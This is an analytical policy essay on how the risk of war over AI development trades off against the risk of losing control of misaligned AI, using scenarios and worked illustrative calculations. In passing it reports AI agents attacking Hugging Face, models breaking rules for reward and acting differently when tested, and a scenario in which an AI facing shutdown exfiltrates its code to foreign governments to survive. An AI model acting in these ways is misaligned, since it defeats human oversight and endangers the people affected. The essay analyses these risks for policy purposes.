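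Many AI failures would not cause a permanent loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 misbehaved, but people could take back everything the agents took over. Whether people can reverse a loss of control depends on how capable the system is when it happens, so timing matters as much as severity. Conflicts also vary in how easily people can recover from them, and a cyberattack on a training run is easier to recover from than a nuclear exchange.

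### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues make the fullest attempt to weigh war and misalignment together. They argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: it could lose the race, the race could cause a war, and everyone, including the winner, could lose control of AI.

Scholars of international relations know the first two from earlier arms races, but Rendall and colleagues think the third requires those scholars to see the problem differently. The scholars usually assume anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it ruled. But if its superintelligence escaped control, the superintelligence might rule instead, a possibility that an analysis of only the balance of power leaves out.

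They don't think a race would automatically lead to war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

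The first danger, losing the race, is the weakest part of the argument. It can also be a reason to race, because a country that holds back is more likely to be overtaken if its rival races. Rendall and colleagues answer that China doesn't appear to be racing and that American haste could provoke it to start. That answer holds if they are right about China. The third danger supports the argument better because it applies to the winner and gives both governments the same reason for caution.

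They rank the third danger highest because of how bad it could be, rather than how likely it is. They quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A modest probability of so large a loss may justify precautions, but it doesn't show that every precaution is worth a greater risk of war.

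### The case for worrying about war first

Other analysts start from conflict. The AGI Rideout strategy from RAND, for example, aims to deter wars fuelled by AI.

The best argument for putting the risk of war ahead of the risk of misaligned AI is that war has a track record. Great powers fought two world wars in the first half of the twentieth century and came close to nuclear war at least once in the second half. Historians can study how leaders misread each other, and thousands of nuclear warheads already exist. No AI system has ever caused a catastrophe by escaping control, so the case for worrying about misaligned AI rests on theory.

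But this evidence is about war in general. No state has ever attacked another to stop its AI research, so the evidence applies to preventive war over AI only by analogy, and the closest cases, in 1964 and 1969, ended without a preventive attack. Meanwhile, the evidence on misalignment has become less theoretical. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and tests in which leading models recognised that they were being tested and sometimes changed their behaviour. These cases are small, and it takes several further assumptions to get from them to human extinction, as it does to get from the Cuban missile crisis to the bombing of a data centre.

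There is more evidence for the danger of war than for that of misaligned AI, but the difference is smaller for the particular war discussed here. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction than he does about either danger. A government could therefore avoid both a great-power war and a loss of control and still face a disaster.

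### When each danger peaks

The two risks may peak at different times. CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. The choices and risks change from phase to phase.

The risk of conflict may be greatest just before slow progress turns fast, when a rival expects to lose power soon and can still act to prevent it. Before then, the breakthrough seems far off, so the rival has little reason to attack, and engineers can usually correct a system that misbehaves. Once progress outruns any response, an attack can't help the rival, and the remaining danger is that the leader can't control what it has built.

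The peak appears in the middle because a rival becomes surer that the breakthrough is coming as an attack becomes less likely to stop it. In this invented example, multiplying the two probabilities gives the rival's estimate of the chance that an attack would prevent a real breakthrough.

| Time before the breakthrough | Rival's confidence that it is coming | Chance that an attack would stop it | Chance that an attack prevents a breakthrough |
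|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| One year | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Three months | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If conflict is most likely in the ambiguous period before AGI, both sides of the earlier dispute over the pace of AI development face a problem. Sarah Kreps wants to shorten that period, which should leave fewer chances for war. But moving faster also brings the last stage closer and leaves less time to learn how to control the systems that arrive with it. Miles Brundage, who wants to slow down, points out in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues that the Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, while AI could transform the military situation within weeks or months. A shorter period could therefore be more dangerous per month. His slower pace would give diplomats time to prepare but might keep rivals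 in the dangerous period for longer.

All this assumes that progress changes speed. If it stays gradual, as Mazarr expects, neither risk has a sharp peak, and governments face a moderate amount of both for years. The rival must also notice the change early enough to act. If it notices nothing, it won't be tempted to preempt when the incentive is greatest, which lowers the risk of war but not the risk of misalignment. Leaders must also believe that the result will be decisive, and so far few seem to.

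The argument also assumes that the attacker is the state that is behind, but *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI. That attack would come after the breakthrough, when the risk of conflict is supposed to fall under this argument. Brundage also describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated weapons react to one another faster than people can intervene. Such a war could start without either side fearing a breakthrough. It becomes possible as soon as both sides deploy enough automated systems, and it stays possible after both have AGI.

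The risk of misalignment may not be confined to one stage of AI development either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that catastrophic risks can recur at several points, including long after the first AGI. A well-behaved first system might be followed by a misaligned one. Rendall and colleagues add that early success could make governments complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led many people to believe that deterrence will always work.

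The argument still helps governments decide what to do first. Hotlines, agreed redlines and pledges not to attack are most useful if they are in place before research accelerates, because afterwards there may be no time to negotiate them. Safety research also has to start early because its results must be ready when the systems are, so a government that waited until it had dealt with the risk of war would start too late.

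### How each danger feeds the other

The most familiar link between the two risks is that states rush AI development because they fear a rival, as the race models show. Rushing gives the rival a second reason for sabotage, because a hurried project might go out of control.

Sabotage may give researchers more time to work on safety, but it could also start a war or make the damaged project less safe. A laboratory that has lost three months to a cyberattack will want to catch up, and it can easily save time by cutting back on testing. It may also move its work to a secret site where outside evaluators can't see it, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. An attack that destroyed monitoring software but left a copy of the model intact would be worse than no attack. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to make AI safer, and the saboteur doesn't control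 whether the victim does.

War can also increase the risk from misaligned AI. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would encourage states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised not to do this, but the Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system known as the "dead hand", and a weaker state that was falling behind might find a similar system attractive. Rivals may also be able to manipulate such systems. In a long war, a government would have strong reasons to deploy AI it did not fully trust, because the enemy might be doing the same.

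Misaligned AI could in turn set states against each other. Rendall and colleagues describe a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor in which a system facing shutdown tries to survive by exploiting the rivalry between states. It sends copies of its code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. The governments with the least to lose would be the most likely to accept. A government that found the code on a rival's servers would have trouble telling whether the rival had stolen it or been sent it by the system.

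People and AI systems could also face a version of the commitment problem. If people fear that an AI system will gain an advantage over them, and the system predicts that they will shut it down, each side may have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. This would apply only if the system had lasting goals of its own and could predict what people will do.

The risks of conflict and misalignment don't always rise together. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously are less likely to attack a rival over it, but also less likely to guard against misalignment.

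Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, treat the risks of conflict and misaligned AI as inseparable. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and that states can build the institutions for this only if relations between them are stable enough. This is persuasive about wars between the leading AI powers, since inspectors and safety researchers can't do much while their governments are at war. It is less clear that stability alone would help, because two states at peace could still let their companies race.

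### When solving one problem worsens another

Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee that AGI could produce sudden "wonder weapons", shift the balance of power, help nonexperts make weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent beyond human control, and cause instability as states race for it (Mitre, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). He drew these five problems from a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. In a talk that June, he added that progress on one of them may undermine progress on others (summarised in SMA, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025).

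Measures that reduce one risk can increase another. The dispute over hardened data centres is one example, since protection against thieves can alarm a rival. Publishing more about a project would reassure the rival but could help terrorists. A new defensive weapon could protect a country against a misaligned system but also convince its neighbours that the balance of power was about to shift.

These trade-offs are common enough that a policy can't be judged by its effect on a single risk. They also vary in size, and Mitre's point doesn't show that the side effects always outweigh the benefits. Determining whether they do requires estimating both.

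### A worked trade-off

Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 6% but raise the chance of war from 1% to 3%, perhaps because one side enforces the slowdown with threats. Suppose also that war is one fifth as bad as loss of control. The probabilities are invented, but the one-fifth weight is within the range that the tournament's extinction figures suggest.

If war is one-fifth as bad as loss of control, the total risk is 10 + 1/5 × 1 = 10.2 points without the slowdown and 6 + 1/5 × 3 = 6.6 points with it, so the slowdown is clearly worth having. It lowers the risk of loss of control by 4 points, so it would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of war by more than 20 points. If war and loss of control are equally bad, the slowdown still lowers the total, from 11 to 9, but it would no longer be worthwhile if it raised the chance of war by more than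 4 points.

The limit is the reduction in the chance of losing control divided by the weight given to war. The last column of this table shows the result if the initial risk of losing control is ten times smaller.

| How bad war is compared with loss of control | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of war, if loss of control falls from 10% to 6% | The same, if it falls from 1% to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
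| One tenth | 40 points | 4 points |
| One fifth | 20 points | 2 points |
| One half | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| Equally bad | 4 points | 0.4 points |

With a weight of one fifth and the lower estimate of misalignment risk, a slowdown that raises the chance of war by 2 percentage points does as much harm as good. Two people who agree about the danger of war could therefore disagree about a slowdown if one takes an estimate of misalignment risk from worried AI researchers and the other from cautious forecasters.

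People might also disagree about how bad a war would be compared with a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and no forecast can settle that. A president who thinks mainly of the people now living in the United States could reasonably consider the two nearly equally bad, since a full nuclear exchange might kill most of those people. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations will give war much less weight, because its survivors could have descendants.

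The calculation treats the two dangers as separate, but the links between them change the result. If one war in four also led to a loss of control, for example because the combatants rushed unsafe systems into use, each war would count as 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 instead of 0.2. The limit would fall from 20 points to about 9, and the slowdown in the example would still be well within it.

Whether a slowdown reduces the combined risk depends largely on how a government brings it about. Suppose covert sabotage gained only a few months, which cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 9% but raised the chance of war from 1% to 4%. If war counted one fifth as much as losing control, the weighted total would fall from 10.2 to 9.8, a small benefit that a slight error in any of the estimates could erase. If the two counted equally, the total would rise from 11 to 13. An agreed slowdown with inspections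 could instead reduce both risks, because it would also give each side less reason to fear a sudden shift in power.

Some measures need no such balancing. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share methods for aligning AI, since no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Better safeguards on Soviet warheads also made Americans safer. The benefit of sharing alignment methods is less clear, because a technique that makes a model follow its owner's instructions also makes it a more reliable weapon. A government could still begin by sharing the methods least useful to militaries, such as tests that detect whether a model is deceiving its developers.
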